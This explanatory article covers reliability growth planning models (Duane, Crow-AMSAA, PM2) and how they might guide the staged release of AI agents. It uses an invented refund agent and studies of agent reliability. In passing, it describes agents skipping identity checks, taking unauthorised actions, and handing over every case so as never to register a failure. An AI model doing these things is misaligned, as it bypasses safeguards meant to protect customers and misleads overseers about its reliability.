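# Planning fixes before and after release: reliability growth models and the staged release of AI systems

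## What reliability growth planning is and how it meets staged release

Reliability growth is the improvement in a system's reliability as engineers find the causes of its failures and correct them. Reliability growth planning means predicting how fast that improvement will come and using the prediction to set a programme's test time, the dates of its fixes and its release date. The methods come mostly from defence engineering. The US Department of Defense handbook *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) defines reliability as the probability that an item performs its intended function for a specified period under stated conditions. It counts an improvement as growth only if it comes from a corrective action, or fix, which is a change to the system's design, operation, maintenance or manufacture meant to stop a failure from recurring. Replacing a broken part with an identical one is only a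 repair, because it gets the system running again without changing the failure rate.

According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), half of the 52 systems that the Pentagon's test office evaluated between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability thresholds, and the Pentagon cancelled none of them. Programmes had tended to assume that they could fix reliability problems later in development or after fielding. The F-22A fighter had been in production for seven years when the US Air Force had to find an unplanned 400 million dollars to address its quality problems and meet its baseline reliability requirement.

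### Failure intensity, MTBF and the cycle of test and fix

A failure occurs when the system does not do what its written requirement says, or does what the requirement forbids. A failure mode is a distinct cause or kind of failure that can recur until someone corrects it. Failures accumulate with use, so engineers count them against exposure, which may be hours, miles, tasks or calls to a software tool. Failure intensity is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure at a given point in the programme. If it is constant, its inverse is the mean time between failures (MTBF), so a system with an intensity of 0.01 failures per hour has an MTBF of 100 hours.

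The intensity falls through a cycle usually known in defence as "test, analyse and fix", which the National Research Council describes. Engineers run the system, trace each failure to its root cause, change the design, and run it again to see whether the failure mode has gone and whether the change has introduced a new one. A worked example from NIST, the US standards institute, shows the result in a 1,500-hour test with eight failures. The third column below is calculated by subtraction.

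| Failure | Test hours at failure | Hours since the last failure | Cumulative MTBF (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 76 | 43 | 38 |
| 3 | 145 | 69 | 48.3 |
| 4 | 347 | 202 | 86.8 |
| 5 | 555 | 208 | 111.0 |
| 6 | 811 | 256 | 135.2 |
| 7 | 1,212 | 401 | 173.1 |
| 8 | 1,499 | 287 | 187.3 |

Cumulative MTBF is total hours divided by total failures. It understates the system's reliability at the end of the test because it includes the early hours, when failures were more frequent. NIST fits a growth curve to the eight points and estimates that the MTBF had reached 333 hours when the test stopped. That estimate depends on the curve; the last four gaps between failures average 288 hours. The eighth gap is shorter than the seventh, as can easily happen when failures arrive at random. With so few failures, nobody could tell from the gaps alone whether the system was still improving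 at the end.

Reliability growth usually slows as a programme goes on. Failure modes with high rates tend to turn up early, and removing one improves reliability a lot. The remaining modes are rarer, so each takes longer to find and removing it helps less. Actual reliability rises in steps, one at each fix, and the size and timing of the steps depend partly on which failures happen to occur.

### Duane's straight line, Crow's model and the defence handbook

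J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that these staircases had a common shape. ReliaSoft's *Duane Model*, a software vendor's reference guide, dates his report to 1962; the journal version that most later writers cite followed in 1964. Duane plotted cumulative MTBF against cumulative operating time for several systems under development, put both axes on logarithmic scales, and found that the points lay close to a straight line. In symbols,

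$$C(t) = \lambda t^{-\alpha}$$

where C(t) is the number of failures so far divided by the exposure so far, λ sets the starting level, and α is the growth rate. Dividing the cumulative MTBF by 1 − α gives the current MTBF, which is how NIST gets from 187 hours to 333 with a growth rate of 0.437.

Small differences in α matter a great deal to a schedule. Doubling the MTBF takes four times the exposure to date when α is 0.5 and about ten times when it is 0.3. Duane thought 0.5 would work for everything, but the Department of Defense handbook rejects this as unrealistic. It gives a historical mean of 0.34 for systems whose use is measured in time or distance, with a range from 0.23 to 0.53. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* puts typical industrial values between 0.3 and 0.6. Some of the spread reflects the effort put into eliminating failures. ReliaSoft's table of slopes lists a computer system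 at 0.26 with the easily found failures eliminated and at 0.36 with all known causes eliminated. ReliaSoft concedes that no theory underlies the line. A planner can therefore estimate α in advance only from the record of similar systems, which is a serious problem for a product with no close predecessors.

Duane's line also has no room for chance. Larry Crow supplied that in 1974, in work associated with the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, and the result carries both names: the Crow-AMSAA model. It treats failures as a non-homogeneous Poisson process, in which the numbers of failures in separate stretches of exposure are independent of one another and the intensity can change as exposure accumulates. The intensity follows

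$$\rho(t) = \lambda\beta t^{\beta-1}$$

with β equal to 1 − α. A β below 1 means growth, 1 means no change, and anything above 1 means that the system is getting worse. (Letters vary between sources: NIST's *NHPP power law* uses β for what the handbook calls α.) The expected pattern is the same as Duane's. The gain, as ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* explains, is that an analyst can now put confidence limits on the MTBF, check whether the data fit the curve at all, and test whether an apparent improvement is larger than chance would produce.

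The curve's weak point is that it is smooth, so it shows reliability rising even during hours when nobody has changed anything. The National Research Council lists this among the model's theoretical problems. A NASA technical note, *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling*, objects to the related assumption that the failure rate keeps falling throughout the test, when growth usually stops before the test ends.

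The Department of Defense issued its first handbook on reliability growth, MIL-HDBK-189, in February 1981 and based it on the work of Duane and Crow. A revision followed in 2009, and the edition cited here, MIL-HDBK-189C, was published in June 2011. It keeps the power-law curve and also includes models that follow individual failure modes and let reliability rise in steps. The planning formula for these models uses inputs that a manager can influence, such as the share of the failure intensity that the programme intends to fix and how well the fixes work. The US Army made one of these models its default for major programmes, also in June 2011. The handbook's cover describes it as guidance only, and its scope clause limits it to systems in development, which excludes systems already in use.

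### Planning, tracking and projection

Engineers use the models for planning, tracking and projection, and the strength of the evidence differs for each. Planning happens before there are any hard data. The planner draws a curve from a believable starting reliability to the goal, reads interim targets off it, and works out how much testing is needed to reach the goal. Tracking starts once failures come in. The analyst fits a curve to them and estimates the reliability of the configuration now on test. Projection adds the expected benefit of fixes that engineers have designed but not yet installed, or have installed too late to be tested. It depends on judgement about how much of each failure mode a fix will remove.

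The National Research Council's panel thought it reasonable to use reliability growth models for planning if comparable systems had achieved the assumed growth, largely because nothing better is available so early. It also accepted using them for tracking if the assumptions were checked, though it suspected that in many cases the models merely fit curves and did no better than ordinary regression would. Without thorough validation, the panel declined to support using the models to predict when a system would reach its required reliability or how reliable it would be at a later date. It expected such validation to show that the models fail "past the very near future". It was less critical of projecting reliability from fixes not yet installed, but warned that the estimates are too high if they ignore failure modes nobody has yet seen. It also warned that when the shortfall in reliability is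 large, the subjective ratings of the fixes limit how much the result should be trusted.

A decision to release now and fix known faults in the next update depends on a projection, and a promised date for reaching the target depends on a forecast. The panel had the least confidence in the numbers for these two uses.

### When the fixes go in

Engineers can correct a failure mode during the test phase in which they find it, correct it afterward, or leave it alone. The handbook calls a mode that will stay uncorrected an A-mode and one that is due for correction a B-mode. It describes three patterns for the timing of B-mode corrections.

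In a test-fix-test programme, testing stops at each failure until the fix is installed, and reliability rises in many small steps. Few programmes can stop that often, so most repair the system, continue testing, and install the fix as soon as it is ready. In a test-find-test programme, engineers only record failure modes during the test phase, then install all the fixes together in a corrective action period. These are called delayed fixes. Reliability stays flat during the test phase and jumps once they are installed. Most programmes mix the two approaches, correcting simple and safety-related faults immediately and delaying the other fixes.

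When a fix goes in during testing, engineers can use the remaining hours to check whether it works and whether it has broken something else. Delaying the fix until the end of the test allows more failures in the meantime and postpones this check until the next phase, so the handbook tells planners to allow for lower effectiveness. It also warns that engineers who start corrective work during the test to save calendar time may produce a poorer fix because they don't yet have all the evidence. With delayed fixes, the reliability estimate has to come partly from engineering judgement, whereas under test-fix-test it comes from data alone.

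### What staged release changes

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a limited set of users, or permits a limited set of uses, and at the end of that stage decides whether to widen access, keep it the same or withdraw the system. This resembles a series of test phases. People use the system, and the developer receives reports of failures and makes fixes during or between stages. AI companies now release many of their systems this way.

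Staged release is attractive because it exposes the system to much more use than pre-release testing does. If a failure mode occurs on average once in 100,000 tasks, a pre-release test of 10,000 tasks has roughly a one in ten chance of finding it. A release stage in which users run a million tasks will produce about ten instances, enough to recognise the pattern and start looking for a cause. But these failures happen to users. People on a test range have agreed to look for failures and can usually stop the trial, but users may not have agreed to this and may be unable to stop it. Each stage therefore yields information by exposing users to harm, and how much harm is fair depends on how bad a single failure is, which mean time between failures (MTBF) does not measure.

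Widening a release also makes its stages harder to compare. Growth models generally assume that only the system changes from one phase to the next. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test and fix in the cold and then test in the heat. Its reliability may drop even though the design has improved, because the heat brings out other failure modes. New groups of users can have the same effect on a software product, because they change its operational profile, the mix of uses, users and conditions it meets in service. The failure rate can then rise after a good fix or fall after a useless one.

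Reliability engineers have begun to apply the method to AI. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) count retraining a model, revising its policy or tightening the checks on its actions as fixes, and suggest measuring exposure in tasks or tool calls. Their one analysis of field data compares 479 disengagements, or exits from autonomous mode, with the miles driven by self-driving cars on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Disengagements per mile fell by about 7 per cent a month at Cruise and 14 per cent at Pony AI, and did not fall at Zoox. Waymo's rate appeared to decline slowly under the usual Poisson assumption, but its monthly counts varied about twice as widely as that assumption allows, and after a correction for the extra variation the trend was indistinguishable from zero. The analysis shows that the method can be used on an AI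 system in the field, at least when its mileage is recorded. However, disengagements are only a loose measure of danger because they exclude hazardous moments in which nobody took over.

For agents built on language models, Pan and colleagues found no equivalent field repository that records the exposure and software version for each failure. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) places reliability tracking last of three stages of maturity and validates only the first, in which gross defects dominate. In the system it studied, one type of finding appeared 45.7 times per run, and the paper predicts that fixing a single hardcoded schema will nearly eliminate it. A growth curve that spans such a large drop would be of little use for predicting later failures.

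AI developers might use growth planning to decide which faults can wait until after release and when a stage is safe to widen. Whether it is accurate enough to be useful for this depends on four assumptions that a defence test programme can largely enforce but a public release cannot. One is that people can define failures and count them against use. Pan and colleagues report that AI has no agreed definition of failure and that exposure is seldom recorded, so nobody can turn the failure counts into rates.

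Reliability growth planning also depends on somebody noticing when the system fails in the field. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current to a technician, who accepts it. Unless someone traces the mistake back, the developer gets no report and the system looks more reliable than it is.

The growth models also assume that fixes work, and that each one lowers the rate of its own failure mode without raising others. Redesigning a bracket may satisfy this, but retraining an AI model changes its behaviour well beyond the fault that prompted it, and can degrade things it previously did well. Finally, the growth models assume that late fixes are affordable. The F-22A is a warning against this assumption, because correcting it meant reworking aircraft. A developer can change a hosted AI model without recalling anything, but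 users still encounter failures until the fix arrives.

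## Define what counts as a failure and how use is measured

Before drawing a growth curve, the team has to write down which events count as failures, how serious each kind is, what mix of uses the system will have, and how to measure the amount of use. A team that leaves any of these definitions vague until results come in can improve its figures by changing what it counts.

### The failure definition

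In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses an agent built on a language model to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's request, looks up the order, applies the shop's refund policy, and then pays, refuses or passes the case to staff. Each request, from the first message to the decision, counts as one task, which is the unit of exposure. The agent fails when it pays a refund that the policy excludes, refuses one that the policy grants, or pays the wrong amount or the wrong person.

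This definition leaves some cases undecided. If a customer returns to the same request the next day, the developer could log one task or two, and the choice changes the failure rate. The developer also needs a rule for handovers to staff. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and refers the case to a person. Under that rule, an agent that handed over every request would never fail, so the developer has to report the share of handovers alongside the failure rate.

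Pan and colleagues also want failure definitions to cover unacceptable processes, such as unauthorised actions and privacy breaches, as well as wrong outcomes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of an airline agent that skips an identity check because the caller volunteers a booking reference. The caller is the real account holder and gets the right booking change, but anyone who guessed a reference could exploit the same shortcut. A count of wrong refund decisions would miss this kind of failure, so the invented refund agent needs a separate count of skipped checks.

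Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure. This standard is harder to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model may write out its reasoning after it has chosen an answer. A reviewer could then be marking text that had little to do with the choice.

The requirement itself may be wrong. The recommended practice on software reliability from IEEE (2008), an engineering standards body, identifies gaps in the requirements as the major problem behind field failures. Tests cannot catch these gaps because they only check the product against its specification. If the shop's policy doesn't cover gifts, the hypothetical agent can turn away everyone who received one without any failure being recorded.

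Errors in answer keys can also distort measured accuracy. Researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations that many developers use to test agents. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, the same agents' measured accuracy rose significantly.

### Failures per task

Suppose the developer releases version 1 of the invented agent to a small group of customers and version 2 to a larger one.

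| Version of the invented agent | Tasks | Failures | Failures per 1,000 tasks | MTBF (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 60 | 3.0 | 333 |
| 2 | 80,000 | 120 | 1.5 | 667 |

Version 2 fails half as often per task as version 1, even though its failure count is twice as high. If failures arrive independently, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of its failure rate to version 1's runs from about 0.37 to 0.68, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The same reversal occurs in real driving data from California, where Waymo logged 224 disengagements to Zoox's 58, but Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times as high.

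Exposure should be measured by use. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest counting use cycles or calls to an algorithm instead of calendar time. For an agent, the failure rate per tool call can change while the rate per task stays the same. If a new version makes twice as many tool calls per task and gets the same number of refunds wrong, its failures per tool call fall by half, but customers notice no improvement. The amount of work per task can also vary within a single version. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' use of computing resources often differed widely between runs of the same task. Tasks are the better unit for the invented agent because each one ends in a decision that can be right or wrong.

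Incident reports that leave out exposure are easy to misread. Hong and colleagues reviewed the 126 cases then in the AI Incident Database, which draws mainly on news reports, and judged 72 to be related to reliability. Deaths or injuries occurred in 29 of the 72. Journalists seldom report harmless failures, so this 40 per cent can't be taken as the share of all AI failures that hurt someone. Pan and colleagues use such reports only to classify causes. They call for registries that also publish the number of systems deployed and the task-hours or tool calls that each incident count covers.

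### The operational profile

A rate per task is still an average over different kinds of task. If p<sub>k</sub> is the share of tasks of kind k and λ<sub>k</sub> is the failure intensity for that kind, the overall intensity is

$$\lambda = \sum_k p_k \lambda_k$$

Suppose that version 2 of the invented agent fails on 1 in 1,000 routine requests and 6 in 1,000 disputed ones, such as when a customer says that goods arrived damaged. If 90 per cent of requests are routine, the overall rate is 0.9 + 0.6, or 1.5 failures per 1,000 tasks. If the next release stage brings in new customers and the share of disputed requests rises to 40 per cent, the overall rate becomes 0.6 + 2.4, or 3.0. Version 2 then looks no better than version 1 did, even though version 2 has not changed.

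The remedy is to record tasks and failures separately for each kind of request, then recalculate both versions' failure rates for the same mix of requests. This works only for the kinds of request that the developer thought to separate. Tests before release have the same weakness. IEEE notes that software eventually passes its own tests, but that this helps customers only to the extent that the tests resemble how they use the software.

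For AI systems, Pan and colleagues replace the profile with a broader "operational envelope" that includes the intended users, inputs, available tools, expected drift in conditions and attacks the system should withstand. They regard test evidence as valid only while these stay materially the same. A change to the prompt, model, policy or tools requires retesting whatever it affects, so every failure record needs a version label.

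Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet write such an envelope for language-model agents, because an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, while its software and data keep changing. They conclude that the classical definition of reliability does not transfer directly to these agents, and offer their own measurements as a stopgap. Their objection is strong for a general assistant with access to the open web, but weaker for the invented agent, which has one policy and a few tools and handles only refund requests, although customers can still phrase those requests however they like.

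### Measured consistency and robustness

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work such as web research and file handling. Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers set the temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from a model's output.

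For each task they took the share of successful runs, p, and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², then averaged the scores over tasks. An agent that always succeeds on a task, or always fails, scores 1. An agent that approves the same valid refund in three runs out of five scores 0.04. With only five runs per task, an agent that decided by coin toss would average about 0.2 rather than 0.

All the models had low outcome consistency. Small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so, perhaps because large models can reach a solution in more ways and vary more between runs. The researchers also computed an overall reliability score from consistency, robustness and how well the agents' stated confidence matched their results. Over 24 months of model releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy climbed steadily on both.

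They measured robustness by changing the conditions and dividing the new accuracy by the original, capped at 1. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task to imitate the way people type. Rewording sharply lowered several models' accuracy on GAIA, but most of the leading models remained robust to it on τ-bench. Changes to date formats and field names had little effect on most models' accuracy.

Tool failures also seemed to do little harm, but the agent had to handle few of them. The test software injected a fault into 20 per cent of calls and then, according to the published pseudocode, tried up to three times to recover by itself, with chances of success of 30, 50 and 70 per cent. At those rates, the agent would have had to handle a fault in only about 2 per cent of calls.

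These scores are not failure intensities, because nobody chose the tasks to match the mix a deployed agent would meet. The researchers used only one software set-up per benchmark, and they warn that running agents at zero temperature may make them look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The low consistency is still a problem for reliability planning, which assumes a failure mode recurs until someone fixes it.

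### Whether AI failures form distinct modes

In ordinary code, a failure mode is often easy to identify. Suppose the shop's returns software closes the return window at noon on the last day instead of midnight. It rejects every request made that afternoon, so an engineer can find the faulty line, correct it, and confirm the fix with a single request.

Suppose the invented agent wrongly refuses one in five valid requests on the last afternoon. An engineer who changes the prompt and reruns one of these requests has an 80 per cent chance of seeing the right decision even if the change did nothing. If the change did nothing, the chance that every run is correct falls below 5 per cent only after 14 runs. The failure mode is real, in that certain conditions raise the probability of failure, but one run is not enough to establish it or rule it out.

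Cause and symptom are also harder to match. If the invented agent tends to confuse the order date with the delivery date, it may refuse valid refunds, pay expired ones and miscalculate late-return fees. A developer who sorts failures by symptom will count these as three failure modes, though they share one cause. Conversely, wrong refusals may come from a misread policy, a failed order lookup or a customer's unusual phrasing. Each cause needs a different fix, which a single label will hide. Pan and colleagues classify AI failures by whether they arise in a component, in the agent's cycle of planning and acting, in actions beyond its authority, or in a network of agents. They add that a severe incident may involve several of these at once.

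A usable grouping of failures needs a rule that the team writes before counting, and two reviewers who apply it separately should get much the same result. Each group also needs a trigger, such as last-afternoon requests, that raises the failure rate when engineers run the case repeatedly. Most importantly, one fix should reduce failures across the group and leave the failure rates of other groups roughly unchanged. The team can check this only after installing a fix, so its first list of failure modes is provisional. If retraining shifts the rates of many groups at once, the boundaries between them mean little.

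The number of failure modes is arbitrary when reviewers can choose how finely to divide the failures and nothing in the data favours one choice. Version 1 of the invented agent had 60 failures. One reviewer might sort them by broad cause into four modes, each with many cases. Another might sort them by product and wording into 40 modes, 30 of which occurred only once. A common rule of thumb estimates the chance that the next failure will belong to a new mode by dividing the number of modes seen exactly once by the number of failures. This gives zero for the first reviewer and 30/60, or one half, for the second, so the same failures would lead them to opposite conclusions about how much remains to be found.

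Total failure intensity is 3 per 1,000 tasks under either grouping. Duane's line and the Crow-AMSAA model use only total failures and exposure, so the grouping does not affect them. It strongly affects models that track individual failure modes, including the planning models managers use to decide what to fix. A developer can test the effect by repeating the analysis with a coarser and a finer grouping. If the release decision changes, the count of modes is too unreliable a basis for that decision.

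### Severity classes

MTBF counts a refund that is 5 dollars short the same as a 20,000 dollar payment to a stranger. The developer therefore sorts failures into severity classes with limits set in advance. For the hypothetical agent, an error of up to 50 dollars is minor, one of up to 500 dollars is serious, and a larger error or any payment to the wrong person is grave.

The cutoffs between severity classes can affect the findings. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each error from 0 to 10, then sorted the ratings into low, medium and high severity. They instructed GPT-4o to rate exposure of personal data as high, at 6 to 8 points, but classed ratings from 5.5 to 8 as medium. This may partly explain why they report that most violations were of low to moderate severity. In the τ-bench tests, the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund, which also counts as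 a failure for the invented agent.

Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. Suppose version 2 of the invented agent makes 1.5 minor errors per 1,000 tasks, at an average cost of 10 dollars, and one grave error per 200,000 tasks, at a cost of 20,000 dollars. The minor errors then cost 1.5 cents per task and the grave ones 10 cents. Halving the minor errors would nearly double the MTBF but cut the expected loss by less than 7 per cent. Version 2 also has a 67 per cent chance of making no grave errors in its 80,000 tasks. A growth curve fitted to all its failures would in practice describe only the minor ones.

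Frequent minor failures suit a growth plan because they supply enough data to fit a curve and to show which fixes matter most. The developer has to guard against grave failures before any occur. It could cap the amount that the invented agent may pay without staff approval, and stop to investigate after a single grave failure. Aircraft certification also sets requirements by severity. Rabanser and colleagues describe how it sorts hazards into classes from minor to catastrophic and aims to keep the probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. They leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent.

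### Attackers

Growth models assume that people run into failure modes at random during normal use, but attackers search for them and repeat whatever works. A false story that gets the invented agent to pay an excluded refund might come up by accident once in a million tasks. After somebody posts it online, it might come up a thousand times in a day. The old failure rate doesn't predict the new one, even though the software hasn't changed. Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their tests.

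Growth planning could still help against attackers if the faults they look for become scarcer as developers fix them. Security researchers have examined whether this happens in ordinary software, and at first they disagreed. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods, and he found no convincing decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. However, the database he used did not reliably record when each vulnerability had entered the code.

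Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), avoided that problem by tracing vulnerabilities through the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritised security. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years from May 1998, and found that 62 per cent had been present since the earliest version in the study. Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 43 to 73 and 18 to 38. Of the seven reliability growth models they tried, one fitted the data and predicted acceptably. It estimated that reports had fallen from 0.051 to 0.024 a day and that about two thirds of the old vulnerabilities had been found. These estimates deserve some caution because only one model in seven worked, but the drop from 58 to 28 does not depend on the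 model.

The main weakness is the measure of exposure. Ozment and Schechter counted reports per day because nobody had recorded how many people were searching, for how long or with what skill. Fewer reports could therefore mean fewer vulnerabilities or less searching. They also merged related vulnerabilities found within a few days of each other, and counted a patch that bundled several undisclosed fixes as one, which they warn may exaggerate how fast the number of remaining vulnerabilities was falling.

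Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox browser data in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They found that both became less vulnerable with time, although today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. With the earlier OpenBSD result, this is reasonable evidence that attackable faults can become scarcer in software that stays in place.

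At the end of Ozment and Schechter's study, 61 per cent of OpenBSD's code had not changed since the beginning, and half of the old vulnerabilities had taken at least 2.6 years to surface. An AI model seldom stays in place that long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.7 less than five months later. Nobody can compare two models line by line to see which weaknesses carried over, so a record of successful attacks on one is weak evidence of how many remain possible on the next. The developer of the invented agent has better reason to expect vulnerabilities to be scarce in the ordinary code around the model, such as its payment limits and identity checks. For the model itself, the developer can pay testers to search for successful attacks and count how many they find per hour, separately from the failures that customers meet by accident.

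## Draw a growth plan that meets the deadline

Once a developer has defined failures and chosen a unit of use, it can estimate how much testing the system needs before release and compare that with the time available. Since 2011, the US Army's default tool for this estimate has been PM2, the Planning Model based on Projection Methodology. Unlike Duane's and Crow's curves, PM2 doesn't need a growth rate taken from similar systems.

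### The inputs

This section uses new figures for a version of the invented agent that is still in testing. Staff send it requests modelled on the shop's past cases and check each decision.

| Input | Symbol | Invented agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial MTBF | M<sub>I</sub> | 100 tasks |
| Goal MTBF | M<sub>G</sub> | 250 tasks |
| Management strategy | MS | 0.9 |
| Average fix effectiveness factor | d | 0.8 |
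| Discovery parameter | b | 0.0005 per task |

The management strategy is the share of the initial failure intensity that comes from B-modes, the failure modes the developer will correct if it finds them. The Department of Defense handbook warns that people often mistake it for the share of failures or modes that get corrected. The invented agent starts with 10 failures per 1,000 tasks, so a management strategy of 0.9 means nine of them come from B-modes, however many B-modes there are. The fix effectiveness factor is the fraction of a mode's intensity that its fix removes. With a factor of 0.8, a mode that caused five failures per 10,000 tasks will cause one per 10,000 after the fix.

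The discovery parameter b sets how fast testing finds the B-modes. Its inverse, 2,000 tasks for the invented agent, is the exposure needed to find modes that account for half of the B-mode intensity. The handbook calls this parameter β, but it is unrelated to the β in Crow's model.

### From the inputs to the curve

The failure intensity at the start is 1/M<sub>I</sub>. After t tasks, testing has found B-modes that account for a share

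$$\theta(t) = \frac{bt}{1+bt}$$

of the B-mode intensity. The share rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The handbook derives this formula by assuming that the system has many independent failure modes whose rates vary according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities.

Fixes remove a fraction d of the intensity that testing has found, so they remove MS·d·θ(t) of the initial total. The remaining intensity is

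$$\rho(t) = \frac{1}{M_I}\left(1 - MS\cdot d\cdot\frac{bt}{1+bt}\right)$$

and the MTBF is its inverse:

$$M(t) = \frac{M_I}{1 - MS\cdot d\cdot\frac{bt}{1+bt}}$$

This is the system's MTBF once engineers have installed fixes for every B-mode found in the first t tasks. The handbook writes the same intensity as a sum of three parts. The next table gives each part for the invented agent, in failures per 1,000 tasks.

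| Tasks tested | A-modes | Left in fixed B-modes | B-modes not yet found | Total | MTBF (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 156 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 250 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0 | 2.8 | 357 |

The last row is the growth potential, the highest MTBF that this design can reach with these fixes:

$$M_{GP} = \frac{M_I}{1 - MS\cdot d}$$

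No amount of testing will reach a goal above the growth potential, and a goal only slightly below it takes a very long time to reach. The handbook recommends setting the goal between 60 and 80 per cent of the growth potential. The invented agent's goal is 70 per cent, which takes 10,000 test tasks to reach. Raising it to 80 per cent, or 286 tasks between failures, would take about 18,600 test tasks in total.

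The model also predicts how many separate B-modes testing will find, which tells the developer how many fixes to budget for. The expected number is

$$\mu(t) = \frac{MS}{M_I\,b}\ln(1+bt)$$

For the invented agent, this comes to about 12 modes in the first 2,000 tasks and 32 in 10,000.

### When the deadline allows only 2,000 tasks

Suppose the shop wants to launch before the holiday season, which leaves time for 2,000 test tasks. The plan then reaches an MTBF of 156 tasks instead of 250. This assumes that engineers fix even the modes found on the last day of testing before launch. If the fix delay is 500 tasks, only the modes found in the first 1,500 tasks will have fixes at launch, and the MTBF will be 145.

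A planner could easily hide this shortfall, because in the handbook's procedure b is not an input. The planner enters the test length T along with the other figures, and the model calculates whatever b makes the curve reach the goal at T:

$$b = \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1 - M_I/M_G}{MS\cdot d - (1 - M_I/M_G)}$$

When T is 10,000 tasks, b is 0.0005. If the planner enters 2,000 instead, b rises to 0.0025 and the curve reaches 250 at the deadline, even though neither the agent nor the testing has improved.

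A consultant raised this objection, among others, after being hired by an Army organisation that wanted to use a different method. Ellner and Herbert (2013) replied in *On Some Properties of a Class of Reliability Growth Planning Models*, on behalf of the Army agency that had helped develop the handbook's methods. They accept that a PM2 curve can reach any goal below the growth potential by any date, but point out that the older power-law curve can too, if the planner assumes a higher growth rate. In their view, b describes the failure modes present when testing starts, so it should not change with the schedule. A planner who gets an implausible b should, they say, reject the plan.

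The handbook suggests checking b by working out what it implies about the failure modes. In the 10,000-task plan, testing finds about 32 B-modes, each causing a failure about once in 4,300 tasks on average. In the 2,000-task plan, it finds only six or seven, each occurring about once in 860 tasks, which together must account for five sixths of the B-mode intensity. A developer with records from similar agents could judge which plan is more realistic.

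Early test results take longer to settle the question. After 500 tasks, the long plan predicts four distinct B-modes and the short plan predicts three, so chance could easily hide the difference. After 2,000 tasks, the predictions are about 12 and 6, but the deadline has arrived by then.

### Ways to close the gap

If b really is 0.0005, the developer has to change something else. The next table shows what each change would have to achieve on its own.

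| Change | What it must deliver | MTBF reached (tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| More testing | 10,000 tasks before the deadline | 250 |
| Better design | An initial MTBF of 160 tasks | 250 |
| Better fixes | Complete removal of every B-mode found | 182 |
| Lower goal | Agreement to launch with 6.4 failures per 1,000 tasks | 156 |
| Staged release | Another 8,000 tasks run by users, with failures reported and fixed | 250 |

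More testing is easier for software than for aircraft because many copies of the invented agent can run at once. Human checking is more likely to be the limit, since reviewing 10,000 decisions at two minutes each would take about 333 hours. The engineers would also have to find and fix 32 failure modes by the launch date instead of 12. Testers could find failure modes faster by sending more of the disputed requests that tend to cause failures, but they would then have to adjust the measured MTBF for the mix of requests that customers send.

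Better design means removing failure modes before testing starts. The National Research Council endorses an earlier Defense Science Board finding that no amount of testing can make up for neglecting reliability in the design. The required initial MTBF is 160 only if b doesn't change. If the redesign removes the most frequent modes, the rest will be rarer and harder to find, and b will fall. If b fell to 0.0003, for example, the initial MTBF would have to be 183.

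Better fixes can't close the gap, because after 2,000 tasks half of the B-mode intensity still comes from modes nobody has seen. Even if the developer also fixed the A-modes it had planned to leave alone, and found them at the same pace, perfect fixes would raise the MTBF only to 200.

In a staged release, customers supply the remaining 8,000 tasks and experience the failures. The model predicts about 38 failures over those tasks if the developer installs each fix immediately and 51 if the developer installs no more fixes until the end. It also assumes that customers send the same mix of requests as the testers did and that somebody notices every failure.

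A combination asks less of each change. Testing 4,000 tasks and raising the initial MTBF to 130 would also reach the goal of 250.

### Historical ranges and two example plans

The Department of Defense handbook gives planners historical figures from a 1990 study of military systems. The ratio of initial to final MTBF averaged 0.30 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.47. Average fix effectiveness was 0.70, with a range from 0.55 to 0.85, and a footnote says that software fixes may be more effective. The management strategy for the newly developed part of a system typically needs to be at least 0.90, and the handbook calls it imprudent to plan on more than 0.96 for most systems.

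The invented plan is within these ranges, but its fix effectiveness of 0.8 is above the average. Small errors in this estimate matter a great deal. At 0.7, the plan would need 40,000 tasks instead of 10,000 to reach an MTBF of 250, and below about 0.67 it could not reach that goal.

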